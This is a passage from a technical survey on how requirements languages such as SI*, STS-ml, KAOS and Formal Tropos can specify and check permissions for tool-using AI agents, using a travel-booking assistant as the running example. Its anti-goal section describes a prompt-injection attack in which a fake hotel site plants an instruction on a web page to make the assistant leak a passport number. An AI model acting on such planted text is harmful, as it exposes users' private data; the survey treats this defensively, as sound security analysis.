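Default denial is weaker than a prohibition. The July 2004 paper points out that an actor without an authorization can still receive one later, from any of several others who may be able to grant it. Its rules therefore include explicit prohibitions that block such grants. The July 2005 rules have none, so Dana's requirement that the hotel agent never get her passport number would hold only until someone added a fact authorizing the agent to have it.

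Negation as failure can also produce false reassurance when the model omits a delegation, whereas an omitted trust fact produces only a harmless false alarm. An owner counts as confident if the model does not show them to be diffident, and diffidence requires a delegation in the model. If the hotel agent passes Dana's card details to a payment company missing from the model, DLV finds no untrusted delegation chain and derives that Dana is confident.

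The checks also don't question what the analyst recorded as normal practice. Massacci and Zannone (2006), in *Detecting Conflicts between Functional and Security Requirements with Secure Tropos*, modelled a bank where a currency trader had hidden enormous losses. One weakness he exploited was that the risk office based its calculations on trades the back office had not yet confirmed, so he could enter fake ones. The analysis found other weaknesses but missed this one, which was embedded in the requirements themselves. Massacci and Zannone thought they might have caught it if they had also modelled the industry's code of practice. Similarly, if the analyst takes "book the hotel" to include filling in whatever the hotel's web form demands, Dana's passport number goes out even though the model satisfies every property.

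The actor-service pairs for which "has permission" holds could serve as the set of allowed effects in the inclusion that Zhou and Zhang require between policy and enforcement. Solving the model doesn't change what the tools can access. The hotel agent may have a token that opens the whole calendar even though the model contains no calendar permission for it, and DLV would report no violation because the token isn't one of its facts.

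## Prohibitions, data use and timing in STS-ml, KAOS and Formal Tropos

The 2005 rules of SI* cannot express prohibitions, purposes or the order of events. Order matters if Dana wants to approve a fare before the assistant pays for it. STS-ml can express prohibitions and purposes. KAOS can express the order of events, as can Formal Tropos, which adds temporal logic to i*.

### Information and documents in STS-ml

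An STS-ml model consists of three connected diagrams, called views, which *Modelling and Reasoning about Security Requirements in Socio-Technical Systems* (Paja, Dalpiaz and Giorgini, 2015) defines formally. The social view resembles an i* diagram, with actors, their goals and the goals they delegate. It also contains documents, with links showing which actor reads, modifies or produces a document for which goal, and who sends documents to whom. "Document" is used broadly to include emails and text messages.

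The information view separates information from the documents that contain it. Dana owns her passport number, and both the scan of her passport and the airline's passenger form contain it. This separation suits software agents because they often copy content between documents. A rule about the number covers every document that the analyst has marked as containing it, whereas a rule about the scan would not cover the form after the assistant typed the number into it.

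The authorization view shows who lets whom do what with which information. Each authorization has six parts:

$$\mathrm{authorises}(A_1, A_2, I, G, OP, TrAuth)$$

Actor $A_1$ allows or forbids actor $A_2$ to perform the operations $OP$ on the information $I$ for the goals $G$. The operations are reading (R), modifying (M), producing a document that contains the information (P) and transmitting such a document (T). $G$ also covers the subgoals of each goal in it, and an empty $G$ covers any purpose. $TrAuth$ is true if $A_2$ may pass the permission on.

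Dana's passport rule then needs three authorizations, with "no" marking a prohibited operation:

```
authorises(dana, assistant,  {passport_no}, {flight}, {R, P, T, no M}, false)
authorises(dana, airline,    {passport_no}, {flight}, {R, P}, false)
authorises(dana, hotelAgent, {passport_no}, {}, {no R, no M, no P, no T}, false)
```

The assistant may read the number, enter it in a form and send the form, but may not alter the number. The assistant needs P because a completed form is a new document containing the number. The airline may read the number and copy it into its own records. Neither may authorize anyone else, and the hotel agent may not do anything with the number for any purpose.

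The rule still has a gap because T doesn't name a recipient. Suppose the assistant sends the completed passenger form to the hotel agent. The assistant has permission to transmit, and the check on purpose covers reading, modifying and producing but not transmitting. The analysis detects a violation of the hotel agent's prohibition on reading only if the diagram has a "reads" link from one of that agent's goals to the form. If the hotel agent only receives and stores the form, no check detects a problem. An analyst can close the gap by drawing a "reads" link wherever an agent receives a document, which is sensible for language models because they process whatever is in their context.

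### Prohibitions and re-delegation

In STS-ml, an actor has a right if at least one authorization grants it and none prohibits it. An explicit prohibition therefore overrides any number of grants, which is what Dana wants for the hotel agent.

If nobody has authorized an actor to use some information, the analysis adds a prohibition from the owner by default. This default prohibition is provisional, and any actor with a transferable permission can end it by granting authorization. Airlines have to send passport details to border authorities on many routes, so an explicit ban on transmission would be a mistake. If Dana leaves T out instead, the airline may not transmit the number for now, and she can add the permission later without contradicting herself.

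An earlier version of STS-ml, described by Paja, Dalpiaz and Giorgini in *Managing Security Requirements Conflicts in Socio-Technical Systems*, treated every operation that an authorization didn't grant as prohibited. In their model of a tax-collection system, a municipality allowed a software contractor to read taxpayers' data, and the tax agency allowed the same contractor to modify and produce it. These authorizations conflicted over all three operations under the old definition, but under the 2015 definition they conflict only over production, which the municipality had explicitly prohibited. If Dana lets the assistant read her calendar and her employer lets it add entries, the two permissions would conflict under the old definition, though most people would see no conflict.

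Dana can also attach a no-redelegation requirement to a goal she delegates. This forbids the assistant from handing the goal to anyone else, whereas setting $TrAuth$ to false forbids it from passing on the permission. She would probably attach the requirement to the flight but not the hotel. The requirement also covers subgoals. In the tax model, the tax agency had forbidden the contractor from redelegating the task of completing the data, but the contractor's plan passed part of that task to another company, and the analysis reported the conflict.

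Paja, Dalpiaz and Giorgini (2012), in *Identifying conflicts in security requirements with STS-ml*, treat all such requirements as commitments, which are contracts that actors make with each other and must honour at run time. An airline can enter into a contract with Dana, but the assistant's operator has to make the commitment on the assistant's behalf and find some way of keeping it.

### Finding conflicts

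STS-Tool, the STS-ml editor, translates a model into Datalog and searches for two kinds of conflict. The first is between two authorizations to the same actor about the same information. They conflict if their purposes overlap and one allows what the other prohibits, if only one lets the actor pass the permission on, or if only one is limited to particular purposes. If a developer authorizes the hotel agent to read the passport number for online check-in, STS-Tool reports a conflict because that authorization is limited to one purpose and Dana's prohibition applies to every purpose.

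The other kind of conflict is between a security requirement and an actor's own plan, which STS-ml calls its business policy. To find these conflicts, STS-Tool generates variants of the model, each of which keeps one branch of every OR-refinement and has actors pursue the goals delegated to them in that variant. Dana's flight, for example, can be booked through the airline's website or the online travel agency. Suppose the agency reads the passenger form, which contains the passport number. The airline variant has no conflict, but the agency variant violates the default prohibition, which applies because Dana hasn't authorized the agency. SI* accepted both routes, whereas STS-ml can show that the agency route breaks Dana's passport rule.

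That result depends on someone having drawn the agency route. A company's procedures change slowly enough to draw, but a language model may choose a route only after it has seen the search results. Purpose limits similarly depend on the actors agreeing on how goals break down into subgoals, as Paja and colleagues assume they do. If the assistant decides for itself that confirming Dana's identity with the hotel is part of arranging the flight, "only for the flight" no longer has an agreed meaning.

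Some of the 32 types of requirement cannot be checked on a diagram because they depend on how the running system behaves. Examples are requirements that an actor authenticate itself, keep a service available 95% of the time or protect a document in transit. The analysis leaves these to run-time monitoring, which the 2015 framework does not include.

To test how the analysis scales, Paja and colleagues cloned the tax model repeatedly, linked the copies and timed the checks on a dual-core desktop computer with 4 GB of memory, averaging seven runs of each analysis. When they treated every refinement as an AND-refinement, which left a single variant, checking models of more than 6,000 elements took about twelve seconds, and the time grew roughly linearly with the number of elements.

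Alternatives took much more time to analyse. The analysis handled tens of thousands of variants in under a minute, but the number of variants grew exponentially with model size. One model with only about 2,500 elements had 1,048,576 ($2^{20}$) variants, which twenty independent two-way choices would be enough to produce. An assistant choosing among airlines, payment methods, hotels and sub-agents could easily have twenty such choices. The study therefore supports using the analysis on large models with few alternatives, and models of tool-using agents don't fit that description well. Testing with cloned models also measures only computing performance. Paja and colleagues list the difficulty of reading large models and learning the language among its limitations.

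### Timing and responsibility in KAOS

STS-ml can forbid a payment but can't make it wait for an approval. KAOS can, because analysts may write its goals in temporal logic. In the notation of van Lamsweerde, in *Elaborating Security Requirements by Construction of Intentional Anti-Models*, $P \Rightarrow Q$ means that in every state from now on, if $P$ holds then $Q$ holds, and $\bigcirc$ means "in the next state". "No payment before approval" becomes

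$$\forall p:\ \neg\mathrm{Paid}(p) \wedge \bigcirc\mathrm{Paid}(p) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Approved}(p).$$

Payment $p$ can change from unpaid to paid only if Dana has already approved it. The variable $p$ must stand for a particular amount to a particular payee. If it stands only for "the flight", Dana's approval of a 540-euro fare still counts after the price rises to 590.

The logic can express deadlines too. With $\Diamond_{\leq d}$ for "at some point within $d$ time units", the goal

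$$\mathrm{Cancelled}(p) \Rightarrow \Diamond_{\leq 24h}\,\mathrm{RefundRequested}(p)$$

obliges someone to request a refund within a day of a cancellation.

In KAOS, the analyst assigns each fully refined goal to a single agent, which may be a person, a device or a program. An agent can be responsible for a goal only if it can monitor or control the goal's conditions. The assistant controls payment if it has the card, but it can't monitor an approval that Dana gives her manager over lunch. The analyst therefore has to introduce something the assistant can observe, such as an approval record in an app, and split the goal. "The software pays only if there is a record" is a requirement on the software. "Dana approves only fares she has looked at" is an expectation about a person, which the software can't enforce.

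The assistant qualifies for the payment requirement because it can look up the record and make the payment. A payment service that checks the record with ordinary code also qualifies. KAOS treats the two assignments as equally valid because its test covers what an agent can observe and do, not how reliably it does it. Reliability is the main concern for a language model that reads instructions on web pages, so the payment service is the better choice.

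The last step turns goals into conditions on operations. The operation "pay" has a domain precondition, that the bill is unpaid, which is part of what paying means. It also gets a required precondition, that an approval record exists, so that the goal is achieved. A trigger condition, by contrast, specifies when an agent must perform an operation. The required precondition is the closest KAOS equivalent to a rule that an enforcement point could apply, and some prototypes now gate the actions of language-model agents in a similar way.

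Making an agent responsible for a goal doesn't mean it has permission to act. If the hotel agent has Dana's card number, it can control payments, so an analyst can make it responsible for "hotel paid" even though Dana never let it use the card. The rules for assigning goals don't require her consent. Dana might also allow the assistant to move her to an earlier flight without wanting it to do so, and no goal can express that, because a goal prescribes an outcome. A required precondition leaves the agent free not to act, but it only restricts an operation. It doesn't record who gave permission to whom, so it can't show whether the hotel agent's authority traces back to Dana.

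Analysts can bring authority in through a predicate. Van Lamsweerde adds a knowledge operator to the logic, under which an agent knows a value if the value is in the agent's local memory and is correct. The pattern for privacy goals is then

$$\mathrm{KnowsV}_{ag}(ob.\mathit{Info}) \wedge \mathrm{OwnedBy}(ob.\mathit{Info}, ag') \wedge ag \neq ag' \Rightarrow \mathrm{AuthorizedBy}(ag, ob.\mathit{Info}, ag').$$

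The goal requires anyone other than Dana who knows her passport number to have her authorization. This covers a case that the STS-ml version misses, because the hotel agent violates the goal as soon as the number is in its memory, whether or not the agent has a use for the number. The analyst has to specify when information enters and leaves an agent's memory, which for a language model means deciding whether its context, saved notes and logs count as memory.

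The analyst also has to define authorization. In van Lamsweerde's banking example, a person is authorized for an account if they are its owner, proxy or manager. This works well in a bank, where the list of roles is short and stable, but it doesn't derive authorization along a chain of agents that Dana has never heard of, as the SI* rules were designed to do.

### Obstacles and attackers

A goal may be properly assigned and still fail because of something nobody thought of. Obstacle analysis, for which van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, supplied formal techniques, is a systematic search for such failures. Let $Dom$ be a set of facts about the world. A condition $O$ is an obstacle to goal $G$ if

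$$\{O, Dom\} \models \neg G \quad\text{and}\quad Dom \not\models \neg O.$$

In words, the obstacle and the facts together imply that the goal fails, and the facts don't rule the obstacle out. To find obstacles, an analyst negates the goal and works backwards. The payment goal fails if at some point an unapproved payment goes through:

$$\Diamond\,\exists p:\ \neg\mathrm{Paid}(p) \wedge \bigcirc\mathrm{Paid}(p) \wedge \neg\mathrm{Approved}(p).$$

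Now suppose the hotel charges a stored card as soon as the free-cancellation period ends:

$$\mathrm{CardStored}(p) \wedge \mathrm{PeriodEnds}(p) \Rightarrow \bigcirc\mathrm{Paid}(p).$$

Substituting the left-hand side for $\bigcirc\mathrm{Paid}(p)$ gives the obstacle:

$$\Diamond\,\exists p:\ \neg\mathrm{Paid}(p) \wedge \mathrm{CardStored}(p) \wedge \mathrm{PeriodEnds}(p) \wedge \neg\mathrm{Approved}(p).$$

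The assistant makes a "free" reservation and leaves Dana's card number, and three weeks later the hotel charges it. The assistant never called the payment tool, so a precondition on that tool would not have prevented the charge. The analyst could prevent the obstacle by requiring approval before the assistant stores a card anywhere. Other standard responses are to weaken the goal, to add a goal of getting the money back, or to give the job to a different agent, such as a card issuer that declines unapproved charges.

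The method finds only obstacles that follow from the facts in $Dom$, so it misses this one if those facts don't include how hotels charge cards.

Some obstacles are deliberate. Analysts model these as anti-goals, which are goals they attribute to an attacker. Van Lamsweerde starts by negating a security goal, then asks who would want that result and why, and refines the anti-goal until each part is either something the attacker can do or a weakness in the software. In the banking example, a thief wants to know both an account number and its PIN. The thief can take a known account number and try PINs until one matches, or take a single PIN and try account numbers. The usual limit of three PIN attempts per account blocks the first approach but not the second, and the second matches a reported attack on a real online bank. The anti-goal tree includes both approaches because the thief can start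 from either the account number or the PIN and search for the other.

For Dana, the anti-goal might be that the operator of a fake hotel site learns her passport number. The attacker can put an instruction on a web page. The weakness is that the assistant acts on text it finds there while the number is in its context. One countermeasure is to keep the number out of the assistant's context and have a separate program fill in the airline's form. The SI* rules can allow this attack, but an analyst who uses anti-goals at least has to look for it.

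Van Lamsweerde had applied anti-goals to only four cases, and left open when to stop the cycle of attacks and countermeasures. Formal analysis is also uncommon in ordinary KAOS work. In most of the roughly 20 industrial projects that *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering* describes, the teams did none, although they found the formal refinement patterns useful as informal guides to missing goals.

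### Searching histories with Formal Tropos

In *Specifying and Analyzing Early Requirements in Tropos*, Fuxman, Liu and colleagues automated the checking of temporal goals for i* models, which is slow and error-prone by hand. Their language, Formal Tropos, treats each element of a diagram as a class that can have several instances, such as several payments. The modeller writes conditions for when an instance can be created and when it counts as fulfilled. A program called T-Tool translates this specification into input for the model checker NuSMV, which searches the system's possible histories for one that breaks a given property.

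An assertion must hold in every history that satisfies the conditions, while a possibility must hold in at least one such history. Checking a possibility guards against rules so strict that Dana can never travel.

Suppose an analyst writes the approval rule like this:

```
Resource Dependency Approval
  Depender Assistant
  Dependee Traveller
  Mode achieve
  Attribute constant fare : Fare

Task Pay
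  Actor Assistant
  Mode achieve
  Attribute constant fare : Fare
  Fulfillment condition
    ∃ a : Approval (Fulfilled(a))

Global assertion
  ∀ p : Pay (Fulfilled(p) →
    ∃ a : Approval (a.fare = p.fare ∧ Fulfilled(a)))
```

The condition on paying accepts an approval of any fare, but the assertion requires approval of the fare being paid. If the model contains only one fare, every approval is for that fare and the assertion holds. With two fares, there is a short counterexample in which the assistant asks for approval of the first fare, Dana approves it, and the assistant pays for the second. Adding `a.fare = fare` to the condition fixes the mistake.

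Fuxman and colleagues found a bug of this kind in a model of university exams. They asserted that every mark corresponds to an answer the student has handed in. An exhaustive search with one instance of each class confirmed the assertion. When they allowed two students, the checker found a violation within three steps. Once one student had taken the exam, the teacher could also give a mark to the other, who had handed in nothing.

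NuSMV needs a finite model, so the analyst has to set a maximum number of instances. There are then two ways to search. An exhaustive search covers histories of any length. A bounded search looks only at histories up to a chosen length, ten steps in these experiments, which makes it much faster at finding an example or a counterexample but unable to exclude a longer one. The exam model had 33 classes and 229 constraints. Fuxman and colleagues gave each run an hour and 1 GB of memory on a 700 MHz Pentium III. For the possibility that a student passes the course, the results were:

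| Instances per class | Bounded search | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.4 seconds | 1,786 seconds |
| 2 for some classes, 1 for others | 55.7 seconds | No result within an hour |
| 2 | 860 seconds | Out of memory |

A current computer would be far faster, but each additional true-or-false variable can still double the number of states. Going from one instance per class to two raised the number of variables from 477 to 1,077.

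Leaving out some constraints can make checking much faster. Constraints only remove histories, so an assertion that holds without some of them also holds when they are all present. In the model with two instances of some classes, an exhaustive search with fewer constraints confirmed in 31 seconds that a student can pass an exam only once. With all the constraints, it had produced no answer in an hour. The checks on two of the four assertions still timed out. Fuxman and colleagues suggest checking only the critical parts of a larger model, which for Dana would be payments and the passport number.

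### What each check guarantees

The four languages can all produce a "passed" result for Dana's trip, but the results have different meanings.

| Language | What a passed check establishes | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| SI* | Duties, permissions and trust fit together under the chosen properties | The model includes every delegation, and the recorded trust is justified |
| STS-ml | No plan in the model breaks a requirement that the tool can check, whichever alternatives the actors choose | The diagrams show every plan, and the actors agree on how goals break down |
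| KAOS | The subgoals, together with the facts about the world, imply the main goal | The facts are true, and each agent meets the goals assigned to it |
| Formal Tropos | No history within the chosen bounds breaks the assertion | The bounds are large enough, and every actor obeys the constraints |

The assumptions about behaviour are the weak point for tool-using agents, because T-Tool considers only histories that satisfy the constraints. If one constraint is that the assistant pays only with approval, T-Tool never examines a history in which it pays without approval, so passing the check is no evidence about what the assistant will do. The assumption is much safer if a payment service refuses unapproved calls, because the constraint then describes what ordinary code does.

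Deleting constraints speeds up the search, and it can also show analysts how much they are relying on the assistant's good behaviour. They can delete every constraint that only the assistant's good behaviour would uphold, keep those that other software enforces, and run the check again. Any assertion that still holds within the same bounds doesn't depend on the assistant behaving well. If "no payment before approval" fails, the counterexample shows which action needs an enforcement point.

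## Which agent permissions the languages can and cannot state

A solver can check only what an analyst has written down, so a good test of the languages is whether they can state the ten points that a permission specification must cover.

Some conditions on a permission can't be stated because the language has no construct for them. Neither SI* nor STS-ml can represent time, for example, so neither can limit a permission to the week before Dana's trip. Others can be written only into a label, such as a goal named "flight booked for at most 600 euros", which people can read but the solver can't interpret. Deleting a file or making a token expire has to happen in another layer, whichever language is used, because a diagram can't carry out these actions.

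In the table, "yes" means the language can state the point directly, "awkward" means the analyst needs a workaround, and "missing" means the language has no reasonable way to state it. The i* column covers iStar 2.0, and the SI* column covers the 2005 rules. Someone more generous about workarounds would change several "awkward" entries to "yes".

| Point | i* | SI* | STS-ml | KAOS | Left to other software |
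|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who acts for whom | Awkward | Yes | Yes | Awkward | Proving identity |
| 2. Action and object | Missing | Awkward | Yes, for information | Yes | Matching names to tool calls |
| 3. Limits on values | Awkward | Awkward; no totals | Awkward; no totals | Yes | Keeping the running total |
| 4. Purpose | Missing | Awkward | Yes | Awkward | Working out what a call is for |
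| 5. Duration | Missing | Missing | Missing | Yes | Expiring credentials |
| 6. Revocation | Missing | Awkward | Awkward | Yes | Telling every service |
| 7. Further delegation | Missing | Awkward | Yes, all or nothing | Awkward | Issuing narrower credentials |
| 8. Human approval | Missing | Missing | Missing | Yes | Asking, and recording the answer |
| 9. Memory and data flow | Missing | Missing | Flow yes, retention missing | Yes | Deleting the data |
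| 10. Accountability | Missing | Yes, without dates | Yes, without dates | Awkward | Keeping the log |

i* doesn't earn a single "yes", as one would expect of a language without permissions. KAOS does best where a rule depends on numbers or on the order of events, and STS-ml where it depends on who let whom use which information, and why. An analyst could use both, but would then have to keep two models of the same trip consistent by hand.

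STS-ml permissions cover only information, so Dana can forbid the assistant to change her calendar but has no direct way to forbid it to buy travel insurance. She also can't easily make only part of a permission transferable. To let the airline pass on the right to read her passport number but not the right to copy it into new documents, she needs two authorizations for the same purpose. The analysis treats these as conflicting because only one is transferable.

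### Prices, withdrawals and short-lived agents

In i*, Dana can depend on the assistant for the goal "flight booked for at most 600 euros". If the assistant pays 700 euros, it fails to achieve her goal, but nothing in the diagram makes the payment unauthorized.

SI* does a little better because the analyst can draw "flight up to 400 euros" as one of the alternatives under "flight up to 600 euros". The existing rules then give sensible results. Permission passes down, so an agent that may spend 600 may also spend 400. Trust of permission passes up, so if Dana trusts an agent not to exceed 400, she also trusts it not to exceed 600. Even attenuation works, as long as the diagram includes every limit that anyone might use.

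The encoding's rules cannot add up what several agents spend. An analyst could write extra Datalog rules by hand, but the diagram that Dana's employer reviews would then contain only part of the permission.

In KAOS, the limit is simply $\mathrm{Spent} \leq 600$ in every state, where $\mathrm{Spent}$ is the total that all agents have paid for the flight. The matching precondition on the operation "pay" is

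$$\mathrm{Spent} + \mathit{amount} \leq 600.$$

This is enough only if payments happen one at a time. Otherwise, two agents could both check the total while it is zero and then pay 400 each. The language can state the rule, but enforcing it requires a payment service that handles requests in sequence.

Revoking permission partway through is harder. Suppose Dana has let the assistant use her travel dates, the assistant has let the hotel agent use them too, and Dana now withdraws her permission. In SI*, the analyst deletes one fact, and on the next run the hotel agent also loses its permission unless it has another from somebody else. In STS-ml, the assistant's grant to the hotel agent stays in the model, and the analysis reports that the assistant had no authority to make it. Paja and colleagues found a similar case in their tax model, where the tax agency had let a contractor modify location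 data that the agency had no right to modify.

Both languages can describe the situation before the withdrawal and the situation after it. Neither can describe what should happen to the room that the hotel agent has already put on hold. KAOS can:

$$\mathrm{Revoked}(ag) \wedge \mathrm{OnHold}(r, ag) \Rightarrow \Diamond_{\leq 1h}\,\mathrm{Released}(r).$$

Whether the room can be released depends on the hotel, and the credential system is responsible for telling every service that the permission has been revoked. Bucci and colleagues recommend giving each delegation an expiry date as well, partly so that the system can eventually delete its records of revoked delegations.

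Suppose the assistant starts six copies of a hotel agent, one for each part of the city, and each runs for less than a minute. The analyst can't name the copies in advance but can give permissions to a role that they all play. In SI*, as Massacci and colleagues describe it, an agent inherits the properties of every role it plays. STS-ml also has roles. The tax model uses one for the company that would select subcontractors, because nobody yet knew which company that would be.

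A role can be given permissions before anyone knows which agents will play it, but it doesn't limit how many will. Each of the six copies gets the full permission, so if the role is allowed to book a room, Dana may end up with six. Someone also has to decide which programs play the role. If the assistant decides, a web page that can influence the assistant can influence who gets Dana's permissions. A KAOS formula can cover every agent of a given kind, including agents that don't exist yet, so the spending limit applies to six copies just as it does to one.

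### Memory and harmful sequences

Dana wants the assistant to forget her passport number once it has booked the flight. STS-ml has no operation for deleting information. If her authorization covers only the flight, the assistant may not read the saved number for some other purpose later, so the model does cover misuse. It doesn't cover keeping the number. With van Lamsweerde's knowledge operator, a KAOS goal can require the assistant to forget it within a day:

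$$\mathrm{FlightBooked} \Rightarrow \Diamond_{\leq 24h}\,\neg\mathrm{KnowsV}_{assistant}(\mathit{passport\_no}).$$

The operator counts only correct values, which leaves a loophole. An assistant that saved the number with one digit wrong would satisfy the goal while keeping the other digits forever.

The last hard case is a series of permitted actions with a bad result. Dana lets the assistant cancel bookings and make new ones. It cancels her refundable hotel room in order to take a cheaper one, and then finds that the cheaper one has gone. The assistant had permission for everything it did. SI* and STS-ml have no concept of order, so their models look the same whether the assistant books first or cancels first. In KAOS, the analyst can require a confirmed replacement before any cancellation:

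$$\forall b:\ \neg\mathrm{Cancelled}(b) \wedge \bigcirc\mathrm{Cancelled}(b) \Rightarrow \exists b':\ \mathrm{Confirmed}(b') \wedge \mathrm{Replaces}(b', b).$$

As written, this would also stop Dana from cancelling the whole trip, so it needs an exception. More importantly, someone has to anticipate the bad sequence.

STS-ml has one construct for dangerous combinations, separation of duties, which forbids any agent to pursue both of two goals, or any of their subgoals. Dana could use it to keep one agent from both reading private files and writing to strangers. But it forbids the combination for every purpose, so an assistant that had read her calendar could no longer send the airline her travel dates. If she splits the work between two agents that can talk to each other, the first can pass private information to the second, which can send it to strangers, unless she also restricts what the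 first may tell the second.

Bucci and colleagues describe a gentler restriction for running systems. A multi-step job starts with a fixed set of permissions and can't use others along the way, which prevents accidental combinations of permissions. People must still be able to combine them on purpose, because useful work often depends on it.

### The Agentic Delegation Policy

Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026) conclude in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary* that existing goal models aren't enough for agents. They say i* and KAOS lack constructs for tiered permissions, memory scope, approvals, handoffs and reversibility. They make this claim in one sentence and don't work through an example in either language.

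They propose two documents instead. The first is the Agency Justification Record, in which a team explains why it needs an agent at all. Its six criteria include whether the steps are impossible to specify in advance, whether the team can limit the harm, and whether the agent would beat the current method by a margin the team sets beforehand. One of their examples, a code review agent, fails four of the six, so the team should use a simpler prompted model. That is also the easiest way to deal with permissions, since a program that never acts on other systems needs very few.

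If the agent passes, the team writes an Agentic Delegation Policy, which sorts actions into three tiers. The agent may carry out autonomous actions without review. It may propose advisory actions but needs a person's approval to carry them out. It may never take prohibited actions, whatever instructions it receives. The main example is a system that prepares hospital patients for discharge, in which one agent coordinates three others: one for medication, one for insurance and scheduling, and one that drafts instructions for the patient.

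| Part of the policy | Hospital discharge system |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Resolve or escalate every medication discrepancy, complete the discharge and get a clinician's sign-off. Stop if chart data is still missing after two hours, the system is unavailable or a clinician takes over. |
| Authority: autonomous | Read the chart, compare medication lists, retrieve schedules |
| Authority: advisory | Flag discrepancies and draft discharge instructions for a clinician |
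| Authority: prohibited | Sign discharge orders, send instructions to the patient, change standing medication orders |
| Memory | Delete the details of the stay when it ends. Anonymised patterns may remain, if authorized and logged. |
| Coordination | Take conflicts to a clinician after a set number of attempts. Hand over to the on-call clinician if time runs out. |
| Assurance | Log every access to data. Test with malicious text in discharge notes and with chains of tools that add up to extra privileges. |
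| Evolution | After a model upgrade, retest the tier boundaries and escalation rules and get clinical sign-off. |

The coordination part also covers harmful sequences by forbidding conflicting combinations of tools and requiring a check by a person or ordinary code before any later action that changes something. The team still has to work out which combinations conflict.

For i*, the claim about missing constructs is right. A dependency can show that a clinician takes over some task, but not when. For KAOS, it depends on what counts as a construct. The language has no symbol for an approval or a tier, but its logic can state all five items if the analyst defines suitable predicates. A single formula covers both approvals and reversibility:

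$$\forall o:\ \neg\mathrm{Done}(o) \wedge \bigcirc\mathrm{Done}(o) \wedge \neg\mathrm{Reversible}(o) \Rightarrow \mathrm{Approved}(o).$$

In words, nobody carries out an irreversible operation until someone has approved it, which is close to the line between the autonomous and advisory tiers. A handoff is a goal with a deadline:

$$\mathrm{Conflict}(c) \Rightarrow \Diamond_{\leq 2h}\,(\mathrm{Resolved}(c) \vee \mathrm{WithClinician}(c)).$$

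What KAOS really lacks is a ready-made vocabulary. Each team has to define "reversible" for itself.

Arora and colleagues don't discuss SI* or STS-ml, but both languages suit their hospital example rather well. The system may never send the instructions, even after a clinician has approved the draft, so the example needs only a fixed division of labour. In SI*, the drafting agent gets permission to draft, and the clinician gets permission to sign and send. In STS-ml, the hospital can explicitly forbid the agents to transmit the instructions or modify medication orders, and can use separation of duties to ensure that whoever drafts the instructions doesn't sign the orders.

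Buying Dana's flight is an advisory action because the assistant itself pays once she approves. The assistant gains permission to pay during the job, and neither SI* nor STS-ml can state that change. An AND-refinement can require both an approval and a payment, but it allows the payment to come first.

STS-ml can express some of the limits the hospital needs on what its agents remember. The hospital can treat a patient's identity and the course of treatment as separate pieces of information, and forbid the agents to produce any document containing the identity when they save patterns for later. It can't use STS-ml to require the agents to delete the rest when the patient goes home.

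STS-ml can't directly express handing a goal back to whoever delegated it, because a well-formed model can't contain a cycle of delegations. If a clinician delegates "discharge prepared" to the orchestrator, the orchestrator can't delegate the same goal back when it gets stuck. The analyst has to add another goal, such as "medication conflict resolved", for the orchestrator to delegate to the clinician.

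The Agentic Delegation Policy has fields for many things that SI* and STS-ml can't express, but the entries are English phrases with no formal semantics, so a solver can't derive anything from them. The authority section doesn't record who granted each permission, so a reader can't tell whether the right to read a chart came from the patient, a clinician or the hospital. It is also unclear how the policy treats an action that appears in no tier. Suppose the medication agent tries to email the patient's pharmacist, and no tier lists that action. The prohibited tier covers actions outside the delegated domain, but this one seems to be within it. Under SI*'s rules, the agent would have no permission because nobody granted it.

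There is little evidence for the policy so far. Arora and colleagues consulted two senior practitioners, one with experience of agents in large companies and one from healthcare, each with more than ten years in industry. The practitioners' feedback shaped the criteria and the tiers. The two examples are illustrations, and the next step is to test the documents on real systems. The consultation gives some reason to think the tiers make sense to experienced people, but it is not evidence that teams who write such a policy make fewer mistakes than teams who don't.

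### The objection that agents are unpredictable

In *4D-ARE*, Yu and Zhao (2026) raise a more basic objection to goal languages. (This is Bo Yu of Tencent, not Eric Yu, who created i*.) They had built an agent for bank managers that worked perfectly on a technical level, but when a manager asked why a region had reached only 80% of its target, it gave more figures and no explanation. They blamed the specification and looked for a better way to write one.

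Yu and Zhao argue that i*, KAOS and Tropos are based on the right idea but don't suit today's AI agents. The languages were designed for agents that behave consistently, but language models are probabilistic. They treat obstacles as exceptions, while an AI agent needs "must not do" rules from the start. They also lead to specifications for code, although people configure these agents with prompts. Yu and Zhao make these points in three short bullets without testing them, and describe their pilot observations as preliminary.

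The first point is wrong about i*, because Yu wrote in 2001 that actors are only partly controllable and predictable, and that most of them are outside the developer's control. He wrote that the analyst "should not rule out any behaviour". He meant people and organisations as much as software, and the description also fits a language model.

The openness that protects i* from the objection is also why it does so badly in the table. A language that rules out no behaviour is useful for thinking about what might go wrong, but poorly suited to forbidding it.

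Eric Yu has since updated the argument in *Agent-Oriented Modeling for the Age of AI*, where he expects probabilistic agents to fall short of the roles they play, just as people do. An i* model can include both the role and the agent that plays it, so it can show the shortfall as a dependency that the agent doesn't satisfy. Yu proposes nine changes to i*, including the addition of learning, actors made up of other actors, and a time frame for each actor, but none of them adds ownership or permission. The time frame can have start and end conditions, but they apply to the actor and not to anything the actor has been allowed to do.

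The objection applies more strongly to some parts of a goal model than to others. A rule forbidding the hotel agent to read Dana's passport number makes sense even if nobody predicts what the agent will do. A diagram of how the agent will book a room is a prediction, and a language model can easily depart from it. In STS-ml, the objection is therefore much weaker against the authorizations than against the check that compares them with each actor's plan.

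The complaint about exceptions applies to i*, which has no construct for prohibitions, but not to STS-ml, where an actor can forbid an operation as directly as allow it.

Yu and Zhao want a specification that compiles into a system prompt, including the rules about what the agent must not do. This may work well for teaching an agent how to explain sales figures. But an enforcement point should restrict payments, and the old assumption of predictable behaviour is still reasonable there.

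### Mistakes that the semantics makes easy

Some mistakes come from the rules of the languages rather than from the agent's behaviour. Experiments are needed to measure how often analysts make them, but we can see where they will occur.

Under the SI* rules, permission for a goal covers all its parts, so a vague goal name can lead to broader permissions than intended. Massacci and colleagues split a bank's goal "offer loans" into identifying customers, managing the loan process and selling the loan. If the bank gives a clerk permission to "offer loans" but means only identifying customers, the clerk is also permitted to sell the loan. The solver can list the permissions it derives, so the bank can spot the mistake.

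A vague goal at the bottom of the diagram is worse, because there is nothing beneath it to list. The solver treats "hotel arranged" as a string of characters, so whoever connects the model to real tools decides whether it includes joining the hotel's loyalty scheme. In an example from Bucci and colleagues, someone wants an agent to pay bills the day before they are due. The agent needs permission to move money, which would also let it put the money into a risky investment.

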